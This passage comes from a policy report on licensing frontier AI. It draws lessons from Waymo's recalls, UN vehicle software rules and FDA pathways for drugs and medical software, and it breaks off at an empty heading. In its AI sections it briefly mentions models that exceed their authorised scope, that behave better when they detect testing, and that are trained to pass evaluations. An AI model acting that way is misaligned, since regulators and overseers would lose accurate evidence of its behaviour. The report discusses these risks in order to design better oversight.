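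In the two 2026 recalls, Waymo instead made its service area smaller first and left the software for later. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company changed its operations the same day. Reuters' *Waymo to recall nearly 3,800 robotaxis over self-driving software issue* (2026) explains that it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy. Restricting service is usually the quickest way to protect people, and a company can do it before it fully understands the fault.

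Waymo also reduced its operations after the construction zone fault, according to NHTSA (2026). *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal record, gives 16 June as the start of the software update, four days after the date on the recall report. The DMV's freeway ban followed five months later. It is unclear how many of the construction zone incidents that led to the ban happened after the update. If many did, the update failed to solve the problem, and the federal recall did not reveal this before the DMV acted.

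California's DMV can immediately suspend the permit for cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, but it has little chance to do so if the company finishes its fix before filing the recall. If the fix works, this avoids needlessly grounding repaired cars. But it also gives the company a reason to take its time in deciding that a fault is a safety defect, because the five-day filing deadline starts only then.

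The great advantage of a software recall is that the fix can reach every car, whereas in a mechanical recall some owners never bring theirs in. The disadvantage is that a defect can reach every car too. The gate and chain report estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software.

### How the UN rules treat updates

Many countries outside the United States, including Japan and the members of the EU, approve vehicles under rules that the United Nations coordinates. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. An authority audits the procedures a manufacturer uses to develop, test, record and deliver updates (its software update management system) and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

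Even with the certificate, the manufacturer has to assess before each update whether the new software could affect anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as its brakes or automated lane keeping. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning. An identification number links the approved software to the vehicle, so an inspector can check whether the vehicle still runs it.

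The UN test is whether an update changes something the authority judged, while California's is whether it changes the domain. A rewrite of Waymo's driving software would almost certainly count as such a change under the UN test if the original approval had covered driving behaviour. The UN test's weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment and has a strong incentive to call a change minor. The audit is meant to catch changes wrongly classed as minor, but an auditor who visits every few years will see only a sample of the decisions.

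California could not copy the system outright, because manufacturers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards instead of having each vehicle type approved in advance. But the state could borrow parts of the system, such as regular audits of a company's update process or a number that identifies the software the DMV last reviewed.

The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems as a whole and planned to vote on it in June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, tests, and reporting once vehicles are in service. It is closer to California's 2026 rules than Regulation 156 is, but it still requires an authority to approve the vehicle.

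### Is the approved version still on the road?

Critics can argue that this kind of permit certifies software that is soon replaced. The test miles and safety case in an application describe one version of the software. A year later the cars may run a quite different version, while the public still sees a company with a state permit. In its comments on the draft rules, SFMTA (2025) makes the related complaint that the safety case comes with no metrics or thresholds a company must meet. This omission matters even more after an update, because a numerical standard would at least let the DMV check whether the new version still met it.

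Defenders of the permit can reply that the DMV does not need to know the code as long as it limits the conditions in which the cars drive and learns about failures. The approved operating domain limits the situations that new software can face. The DMV also collects data on failures and can ask which software version was involved in an incident. It can then restrict the service or require safety drivers again.

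The June recall supports the defenders on one point. Requiring approval for every update delays repairs as well as new mistakes, and the repairs may be more urgent for a system already in service. Waymo began sending out its fix on 16 June. If every update had needed an amended application, the DMV would have had 30 business days, until late July, just to check that the paperwork was complete. While Waymo waited, its cars would have had to stay off the affected roads or keep driving with a known fault.

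But reporting and recalls only work after something has gone wrong, and a bad update can do a lot of harm before anyone reacts. Suppose a new version causes a serious crash every 100,000 miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. If 40 cars receive it, we would expect the first crash after about 17 days. If all 3,871 cars in the June recall received it at once, we would expect nearly six crashes on the first day. A staged rollout therefore provides much of the protection of reviewing each update, with little delay. Waymo describes staging its rollouts, but California's deployment rules do not require it.

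The rules also treat a small repair and a complete rewrite the same way. Regulators could reasonably let companies release repairs immediately and review a new driving system before it carries passengers. But the boundary is hard to define, because changing a few lines can alter a car's behaviour more than a large rewrite does. The Food and Drug Administration has tried another approach for medical software, approving a maker's list of future changes in advance.

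### What could serve as a domain for a general-purpose model?

To license AI models the way California licenses robotaxis, a regulator would need a limit that stays fixed while the model changes. For robotaxis, that limit is the operational design domain, which sets where and when a car may drive itself. A company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the domain, and breaches are easy to see, such as a car driving itself on a freeway that the domain excludes. The company can also shrink the domain within a day, as Waymo did after the flood. A general-purpose model has no roads or operating hours to restrict, but its licence could limit its capabilities, who can use it, or which tools it can operate.

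A capability threshold would let a developer release new versions without review as long as each scored below an agreed level on tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. This would remove many reviews. A cheaper model like GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, might need none if the regulator had already approved a stronger one. But a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, and the tests may miss something. Users can also make a model more capable after its release, with better instructions or additional software, so it can cross the threshold without an update.

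Capability is also a poor guide to behaviour. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough, which is a separate matter from skill. An update could make a model less reliable in this way without changing its scores on dangerous skills. The licence would then have the same gap as California's list of changes.

Access tiers are easier to enforce because the developer controls the accounts and an auditor could check them. Anthropic already uses tiers to separate Fable from Mythos, and a licence could require a new application before a developer moved a model to a wider group. The limit fails if someone steals an account or lies about who they are, and it cannot work for a model whose weights anyone can download. It also does little about the widest tier, where most people use the model.

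Limits on which tools a model can use come closest to a physical boundary. A licence might allow a model to search the web and run code in an isolated environment, but not to send money, operate industrial equipment or act on other companies' systems without a person's approval. The developer can enforce these limits with ordinary software outside the model, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. It can also withdraw a tool quickly when something goes wrong. The main difficulty is that outside customers connect models to their own tools, and the developer may not know what those tools do. Tool limits also can't prevent harm that comes from the answer itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

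Access and tools are better suited than capability to the fixed part of a licence, because a developer knows in advance when it will change them. It would be better to test the capability of each new version. A list modelled on California's might then require a new application when a developer offers a model to a wider group, gives it a more powerful class of tool, removes a safeguard, or finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

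Such a list would still miss changes in behaviour, and this would matter more for AI than for cars. A robotaxi can do few things inside its domain, and most of its serious mistakes leave a damaged vehicle or a witness. A model with access to a web browser and a code editor can do far more, and a harmful mistake it makes in somebody's code might go unnoticed for months. A regulator could require developers to run the same behavioural tests on every version and to apply again if the results worsen by more than an agreed amount. It would have to keep some tests private and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

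## Faster drug review and approval on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used two of the three remedies proposed for AI licensing. It reviews some drug applications faster than others, and it approves some drugs on early evidence while their makers finish the trials. Researchers have followed these drugs for decades, so the FDA's record is probably the best evidence on whether a regulator can speed up without letting more bad products through.

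### What each pathway changes

Before a company can sell a new drug, it runs clinical trials, usually for years, and submits the results to the FDA. The FDA's *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review* lists four long-standing ways to speed this up. They act at different points in the process, and one drug can qualify for several.

| Pathway | What it changes |
|---|---|
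| Fast track | The company meets the FDA earlier and more often, and can submit finished parts of its application before the rest |
| Breakthrough therapy | The company gets the same benefits, plus intensive advice on its trials and attention from senior staff |
| Priority review | The FDA aims to decide in six months instead of ten |
| Accelerated approval | The FDA accepts an early measure of benefit, and the company must confirm the benefit later |

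Fast track and breakthrough status help a company collect the right evidence the first time. They also allow rolling review, in which reviewers can start reading before the application is complete. Priority review moves an application up the queue. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts only after a 60-day check of the application, so the total time is about eight months for priority review and twelve for standard review.

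Accelerated approval is the only one of the FDA's four expedited programs that lowers the evidence a drug needs to enter the market. The FDA can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a shrinking tumour, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit exists. According to CenterWatch's *FDA expedites drug/biologic development and approval*, this does not shorten the FDA's review. It saves time earlier, because a trial can measure tumour shrinkage in months but may need years to show that patients live longer.

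### Fees, staff and deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that critics complained less about the drugs the agency rejected than about how long it took to approve the others. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid fees to fund more reviewers and the FDA committed to time goals in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent each year on reviewing new drugs.

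The extra staff and the deadlines were introduced at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to faster review. This matters because more reviewers can do the same work sooner, whereas a deadline may lead reviewers to stop before they have finished.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for signs of the second effect in a 2008 study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or the FDA added a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. Such problems occurred in 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of the others.

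The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. Even if every record is correct, chance means the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 18 percentage points.

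The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues covers a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It finds that decisions pile up just before deadlines and that these approvals have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest this may be because the agency cuts back final discussions of a drug's label and risk management when time runs short. The agency also has an incentive to put deadlines first, since a missed deadline is obvious at once and can cost it funding, while a bad approval may take years to come to light.

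Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data and disagreed. After correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other plausible explanations to the model, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but the objection is serious. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, so a drug with worrying side effects is more likely to still be under review at the deadline. Such a drug might have caused the same problems after a longer review.

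The research gives a reason to worry about deadlines but does not establish that they make drugs less safe. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that deadlines could do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner. A small precaution would be to let reviewers extend the deadline when they have a specific unanswered question.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which is meant to cut the review of a complete application to one to two months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says the standards for approval stay the same. The speed is supposed to come from rolling review, closer contact with the company before it files, and a council of senior officials who discuss each application with the review team. When the FDA announced the first nine vouchers, it kept the right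 to take longer if, for example, an application is incomplete.

By November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and the FDA had approved 12 of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The approvals include a gene therapy for a form of hereditary deafness and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. Some companies received vouchers long before they were ready to apply, so these figures don't give a pass rate. Compass Pathways, for example, got a voucher for its psilocybin depression treatment in April 2026 and finished its application only in the autumn. It is also too early to judge the safety of the approved drugs, since rare side effects can take years to appear.

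The voucher programme may already be over. BioSpace, citing Reuters, reports that the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, that new applications are not advancing, and that the council has stopped meeting. The FDA says work on the pilot is continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* warns that the nine products still in the programme could return to the standard review time of 10 to 12 months.

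Critics object to both the speed of the reviews and how the FDA chose the voucher recipients. The five priorities that can earn a voucher include US manufacturing and affordability, and the announcement of the first vouchers mentioned lower prices under the government's "Most Favored Nation" policy. In a letter to the FDA, the consumer group CSPI (2026) and other signatories argued that such priorities are outside the agency's remit and politicise the selection, and that the short timeline endangers consumers. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the FDA did not answer several inquiries from Congress about the programme.

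The complaint about selection is stronger than the FDA's defence of its standards suggests. Where a company builds its factory has no bearing on how long it takes to check whether its drug is safe. An AI regulator that could choose who gets a fast review would have even more bargaining power. A 14-day review instead of a 90-day one would save a developer more time than a model typically spends in first place, so developers would have a strong reason to offer political concessions for the faster review. Published criteria based on risk and public need would limit such deals.

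### How many early approvals worked out

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA records to follow cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug (an "indication") separately. Of the 129 indications, 46 were approved from 2013 to 2017 and so had more than five years of follow-up.

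Twenty of the 46, or 43%, had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Nineteen had not, and seven had no results yet. Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including at least nine that had shown neither benefit.

This was possible because the FDA often accepted a second early measure as confirmation of the first. Of the 48 cancer drug approvals it converted from accelerated to regular between 2013 and 2023, 19 rested on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Seven rested on tumour response, and the FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Edward Cliff says that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an approval, because it becomes harder to make the company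 finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

A drug may extend survival even if its trial fails to show it. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which hides some of the difference between the groups. A small trial can also miss a modest effect. The 43% figure therefore includes only proven successes, and the share of drugs that help is probably somewhat higher.

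*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a survival benefit in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, against 3.70 years for the rest, so a long wait for confirmation is a weak sign that a drug does not extend survival. Negative results can take even longer to appear. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes four cancer indications that eventually lost their approval. Their first negative results became public between 12 and 113 months after the FDA granted accelerated approval.

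This evidence doesn't show whether early approval was a mistake, because it leaves out what patients would have lost by waiting. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that loss for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The study identified 90 cancer indications with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and estimated how many people took a drug for each one before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or withdrew it. It combined these numbers with trial results to model how much longer patients lived than they would have on the older treatments.

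About 179,000 people received the drugs early and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. But most gained little or nothing. Only 45% took a drug with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

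The estimate may slightly overstate the benefit, partly because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit. The result still supports a reasonable case for accelerated approval. A programme can be worthwhile when most of its products disappoint, as long as a few are very good and the failures mainly waste money. The case is weaker where patients suffered side effects or passed up a better treatment.

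### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, shows how the confirmation stage can break down. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. When the company analysed the full data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. It found no benefit in the other trial, which had the same design.

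In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval anyway in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid, a measure that the FDA had not asked the advisers to consider as grounds for approval. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

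The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. Meanwhile the company could sell the drug, initially for $56,000 a year, although about a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling visible on scans, usually without symptoms. Sales were poor, partly because Medicare decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which left unresolved whether the drug helped patients. It said the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness.

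Amyloid had some value as an early measure of whether an Alzheimer's drug works. Lecanemab, which clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, though doctors disagree over whether patients would notice the difference. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, when its makers had already completed that trial, and full approval six months later. Aducanumab had received accelerated approval based on the same measure, but its benefit was never confirmed. Much of the risk in a provisional approval depends on how far along the confirmatory study is when sales begin.

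### The 2022 law

Since Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022, the FDA has been able to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before its drug receives accelerated approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set the conditions of the trial, which can include how many patients to enrol and when to finish. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is a violation.

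The law also made it easier to withdraw a drug. The FDA previously had to offer a formal hearing, which a company could use to keep a failed product on sale longer. The new procedure still gives the company an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a chance to appeal in writing. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) says the agency can now withdraw such drugs "more quickly".

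Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 for approvals between 2013 and 2017. But the law does not require confirmatory trials to measure survival or quality of life, so a company may still be able to use one early measure to confirm another.

### What would count as early evidence about an AI model?

Carpenter turned to AI in 2024, when he and Carson Ezell published *An FDA for AI?* *Certified Safe* (2024) favours the idea and calls for serious consideration of "approval regulation", under which a frontier developer would need official permission at set points. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply such rules to frontier models.

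For a provisional AI licence, the early measure would be the model's results in tests before release, such as how well it can break into computer systems and how often it exceeds its authority in simulated work. The real outcome would be the harm it causes or helps people cause once it is in use.

It is hard to know how well a model's test results predict the harm it will do after release. Cancer researchers can compare tumour shrinkage with survival across many trials, and Naci and colleagues still describe the association between such early measures and patient outcomes as weak to moderate. AI researchers have far fewer models to compare, and nobody keeps a complete record of the harm each one does. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

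With accelerated approval, the main open question is whether the drug works. Customers can judge for themselves whether an AI model is useful, and the licence would exist because of the harm it might do. A provisional licence would therefore accept weaker evidence about harm, which is what the regulator is supposed to check. Somebody with advanced cancer can reasonably choose to take an unproven drug, but a model's risks would also fall on others who never agreed to them, such as a hospital whose network criminals attack with the model's help.

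The financial case for early drug approval is also weaker when applied to frontier AI. Three cancer approvals produced most of the benefit, while a typical failure cost money and did limited damage. The worry with frontier AI is that one or two bad releases could do most of the damage, in which case a high average success rate would offer little reassurance.

### Could a confirmatory study finish in time?

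The developer would naturally be responsible for the study, as the drug company is now, because it has the usage records and earns the revenue. But it has an interest in finding no problems, so the regulator should decide before release which failures to count, how many tasks to sample, and what result would end the licence. Independent researchers would need access to enough of the records to check the findings. This would not work for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot see what most people do with it.

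The drug timetable is far too slow for AI. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs with accelerated approval, finds that the FDA allowed a median of 49 months for confirmatory trials. OpenAI's two Astra releases came 75 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release about 20 flagship models before the study of the first one was due.

Evidence about a popular model can accumulate much faster than evidence about a drug. Suppose a model exceeds its authority once in every 100,000 tasks and customers give it 10 million tasks a day. It would do so about 100 times a day, and researchers could get a good estimate of the rate within a week if reviewers could recognise the cases. A developer could also give randomly chosen customers stricter safeguards and compare the results, which is close to a proper trial.

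A provisional licence could work for frequent failures that a company can detect and correct, but it is a poor fit for the rare catastrophes that lead many people to want licences. If a type of model would help somebody carry out a biological attack once in ten years, a regulator would learn almost nothing from 75 days without one. The regulator would have to judge the risk of such catastrophes as well as it could before release.

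A developer that replaces its model every few months could also abandon one study after another on the grounds that the product was no longer on sale, which is how the aducanumab trial ended. A regulator could prevent this by attaching the duty to the company and refusing its next provisional licence until the last study is complete. The results might come too late to protect users of the old model, but they would still help with its successor if the two were similar enough. A regulator could also borrow from the 2022 law and require the study to start before general release, with a small group of customers whose use the developer monitors closely.

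A model that runs on the developer's own servers should be easier to withdraw than a drug, because the company can switch it off within hours, even if customers who depend on it object.

### Speed from staff and speed from weaker evidence

Faster drug approval can mean less waiting or a lower standard of proof. At the FDA, extra reviewers and rolling submission cut the time applications spend waiting without changing what the company has to prove. Accelerated approval lowers what it has to prove. A deadline can cut waiting if the agency has enough staff to meet it, but can lower the standard of proof if it doesn't.

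Extra staff would probably speed up AI reviews more than drug reviews. Measuring five-year survival takes five years regardless of funding, but testers with enough computing power can run thousands of AI tests at once. Specialists will still need time for some work, such as learning how to get around a new model's safeguards. The FDA also spent $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about 45 times the $15 million budget of CAISI, the American office that tests frontier models. Fees from developers could close some of the gap, as they did for drugs, but the regulator would then depend on the companies it judges for part of its income.

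Even with enough staff, a review that met the voucher's target of one to two months would use up most or all of a typical seven-week lead. Reviewers would therefore need access while the developer was still training and testing the model, much as the FDA reads parts of an application before the rest arrives. They would then have to check that their early findings still applied to the final version.

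The law should also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. When the FDA misses a review goal, the drug still can't be sold without approval. An AI law could instead let the developer release a model if the regulator had not objected within 14 days. Under that rule, a shortage of reviewers would have the same effect as a lower standard of evidence.

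## How the FDA handles medical software that keeps changing

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease counts as a medical device, and its maker often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The device rules date from 1976 and suit hardware better than software. According to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), hardware makers modify their products every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months. OpenAI and Anthropic also release models roughly every few weeks to months.

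The FDA has tried two ways to avoid requiring a new application for every change. In the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, it planned to vet a company and then review that company's products lightly or not at all. The pilot ran from 2017 to 2022 and never got beyond testing. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises a device together with a list of changes the manufacturer may make later. These plans are now part of federal law, although few devices have one.

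### What Pre-Cert offered companies

In September 2017 the FDA chose nine companies for the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Officials then visited each company for two days to look for habits that produce good software, according to *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff.

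The 2019 plan turned these visits into an "Excellence Appraisal" of two to five days. Appraisers would judge the company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture". They would look for evidence in twelve areas of its work, such as how it tests software and controls changes.

A company that did well but had little experience would get Level 1 certification and could sell certain lower-risk software without review. A company with a proven record would get Level 2 and could do the same with some moderate-risk software. For the riskiest products, such as a program that diagnoses a life-threatening condition, both kinds of company would still need a streamlined review of each new product and each major change, though even here minor changes would need no review.

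The streamlined review would leave out most of the paperwork about how a company develops software, because the appraisal would already have covered it. Reviewers would focus on the product itself, including its clinical data, cybersecurity and hazards. The FDA also considered letting them inspect test logs and the development environment directly, since they might have learned more that way than from a written summary.

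Certified companies would send the FDA regular reports on their performance, perhaps every quarter. A merger, a change of leadership or a recurring safety problem could lead to another appraisal. This scheme closely resembles the developer licence that some people now propose for AI.

The plan had some weak points. A company could choose which business unit the FDA would appraise, so a large company could put forward its best unit. Companies would also choose many of their own performance measures. One of the FDA's examples was the time a company takes to bring software changes to market, which measures commercial speed better than it measures safety.

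### Objections from Congress and industry

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in October 2018. RAPS's *Senators Urge FDA to Clarify Intentions* reports that they could not tell which legal powers the agency was using, or whether it would need new ones to certify companies outside a pilot. Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's work on digital health, had said the agency could test the programme under its existing powers.

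Some of the companies that Pre-Cert might have helped had doubts too. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, questioned the program's legal basis in comments to the FDA, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Top Democrats Question FDA Pre-Cert Program Safety"*. Mondaq's *Software Update* describes small companies' worry that an appraisal would take at least as much work as an ordinary application. A company with only one product has little to gain, because the certificate's main benefit is easier review of later products.

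The FDA answered the senators in June 2019. It called the effort critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field, according to MedTech Dive. On safety, its published plan required products from certified companies to meet the same legal standards as any others. Only the timing and source of the evidence would change.

The senators were not satisfied with the FDA's reply, and in October 2019 they released it and sent 18 more questions. *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists two main concerns: whether the proposed system could protect the public and whether the FDA had the authority to run the pilot. The FDA eventually conceded much of the legal argument.

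### Why the FDA ended the pilot

The FDA ran the pilot through De Novo classification, an existing route for new types of device that pose low to moderate risk, to stay within its powers. Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, argues that the agency did this in response to the senators and diluted the pilot as a result. Officials prepared mock applications in the Pre-Cert style and compared them with the ordinary De Novo review of the same products. Every real application went through the ordinary review, so no product reached the market through Pre-Cert.

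The FDA's precertification pilot produced little evidence. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions. The FDA therefore limited the pilot to nine companies, and few of their products suited the De Novo route.

De Novo also caused a problem for the products that did suit it, because when the FDA authorises a new type of device this way, the conditions it sets also apply to similar devices that follow. Conditions written for an appraised company would therefore have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised. The FDA also couldn't make the nine companies hand over anything beyond what the law already required. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

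The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. It took five years to reach this conclusion, though the senators had raised the question in the second year.

The pilot's other findings matter more for AI, because they concern problems that a new law would not have fixed. The FDA began its appraisals without set criteria so that it could learn what to measure, but the results were too vague to support decisions about products. By the end it had collected 250 possible indicators and metrics, covering defects, complaints, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update, among other things. It learned more from tracking such figures over time than from reading a company's written procedures.

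The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace product reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for risky or novel ones. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

### How a change control plan works

The FDA first described change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper on medical AI, while Pre-Cert was still running. Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022, in the same law that tightened accelerated approval for drugs. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, which reproduces a later FDA draft, explains that the law's new section 515C covers device changes that would otherwise need another application.

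The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The final version covered all AI instead of concentrating on machine learning, and added a section on tracking software versions (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). It otherwise changed little from the draft, according to Baumhardt (2025, *Small Change*). The FDA published the latest revision in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). The agency has also drafted guidance for all medical devices and lists the final version as a priority for fiscal year 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*).

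A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their likely benefits and risks.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, points out that the protocol should include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. For example, a maker might commit to releasing a retrained model only if it still detects 90% of cases in a test set never used for training.

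The FDA reviews the maker's plan for future changes along with the device. After that, the maker can release any change the plan covers without submitting a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The maker usually runs the tests itself, much as aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying their planes, but the FDA has already agreed to the tests and the criteria for passing them.

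### Updating Fibresolve

Fibresolve is AI software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the plan governed a later update to the diagnostic model.

The plan allowed specified changes to the model, and its protocol covered how the maker would manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly rules out). The maker used separate patients for training and testing, and had to check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for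 patient subgroups.

A change not listed in the plan would need a new application if it was significant enough to have needed one without a plan. Using Fibresolve to diagnose a different lung disease, for instance, would presumably fall outside the plan. The plan allowed retraining, but a retrained model that missed its accuracy targets could not be released under it.

The fixed targets stop overall accuracy from falling below the level the FDA accepted. The subgroup check is weaker if each version is compared only with the one before it, because such comparisons usually tolerate a small decline. If the allowed decline were two percentage points, five monthly updates could make the software ten points worse for one group of patients without failing any comparison. A regulator can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one it originally reviewed.

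### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices authorised by the FDA have change control plans. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43, or 5.4%, had one (summarised in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently selected devices differently, since the first averages about 265 devices a year.

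Dabek's team also checked whether the plans included a list of modifications, a testing protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for telling users about changes. It found all four in 72% of them. One plan in ten did not report a list of modifications, which is surprising because the list is the main purpose of a plan. The team worked from FDA databases, so some plans may be more complete than the public record shows. A plan with all four elements can also set a test that is too easy to pass.

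The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to wider use are still unknown. One likely reason is that many makers don't expect to change their software enough to need another application. Others may be unable to describe a useful change a year or more before they make it. If the second reason is common, such plans would be hard to use for frontier AI, because its developers know less about what their next product will be able to do.

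### Why the plans survived and Pre-Cert did not

Part of the answer is that Congress wrote change control plans into law three months after the FDA reported that Pre-Cert would need legislation. But legislators also had to accept much less with the plans. Pre-Cert would have let some companies sell entirely new products without review, while a plan covers only named changes to a device that the FDA has already examined.

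Plans are also easier to enforce. If an update makes a diagnostic program miss more cancers, the FDA can check whether the change was on the plan's list, whether the maker ran the agreed test and whether the software passed. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would have had to judge whether a company with a good record still had an excellent culture, which a company that lost its certificate could easily have disputed.

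The FDA still learned something from appraising companies. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes its later action plan for medical AI as an evolution of Pre-Cert's approach, which followed products throughout their lives. A change control plan also depends on the company's competence, because the company carries out the tests. But the FDA can judge that competence by the results for a particular device, which is easier than certifying it in general.

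### Could a frontier developer list its changes in advance?

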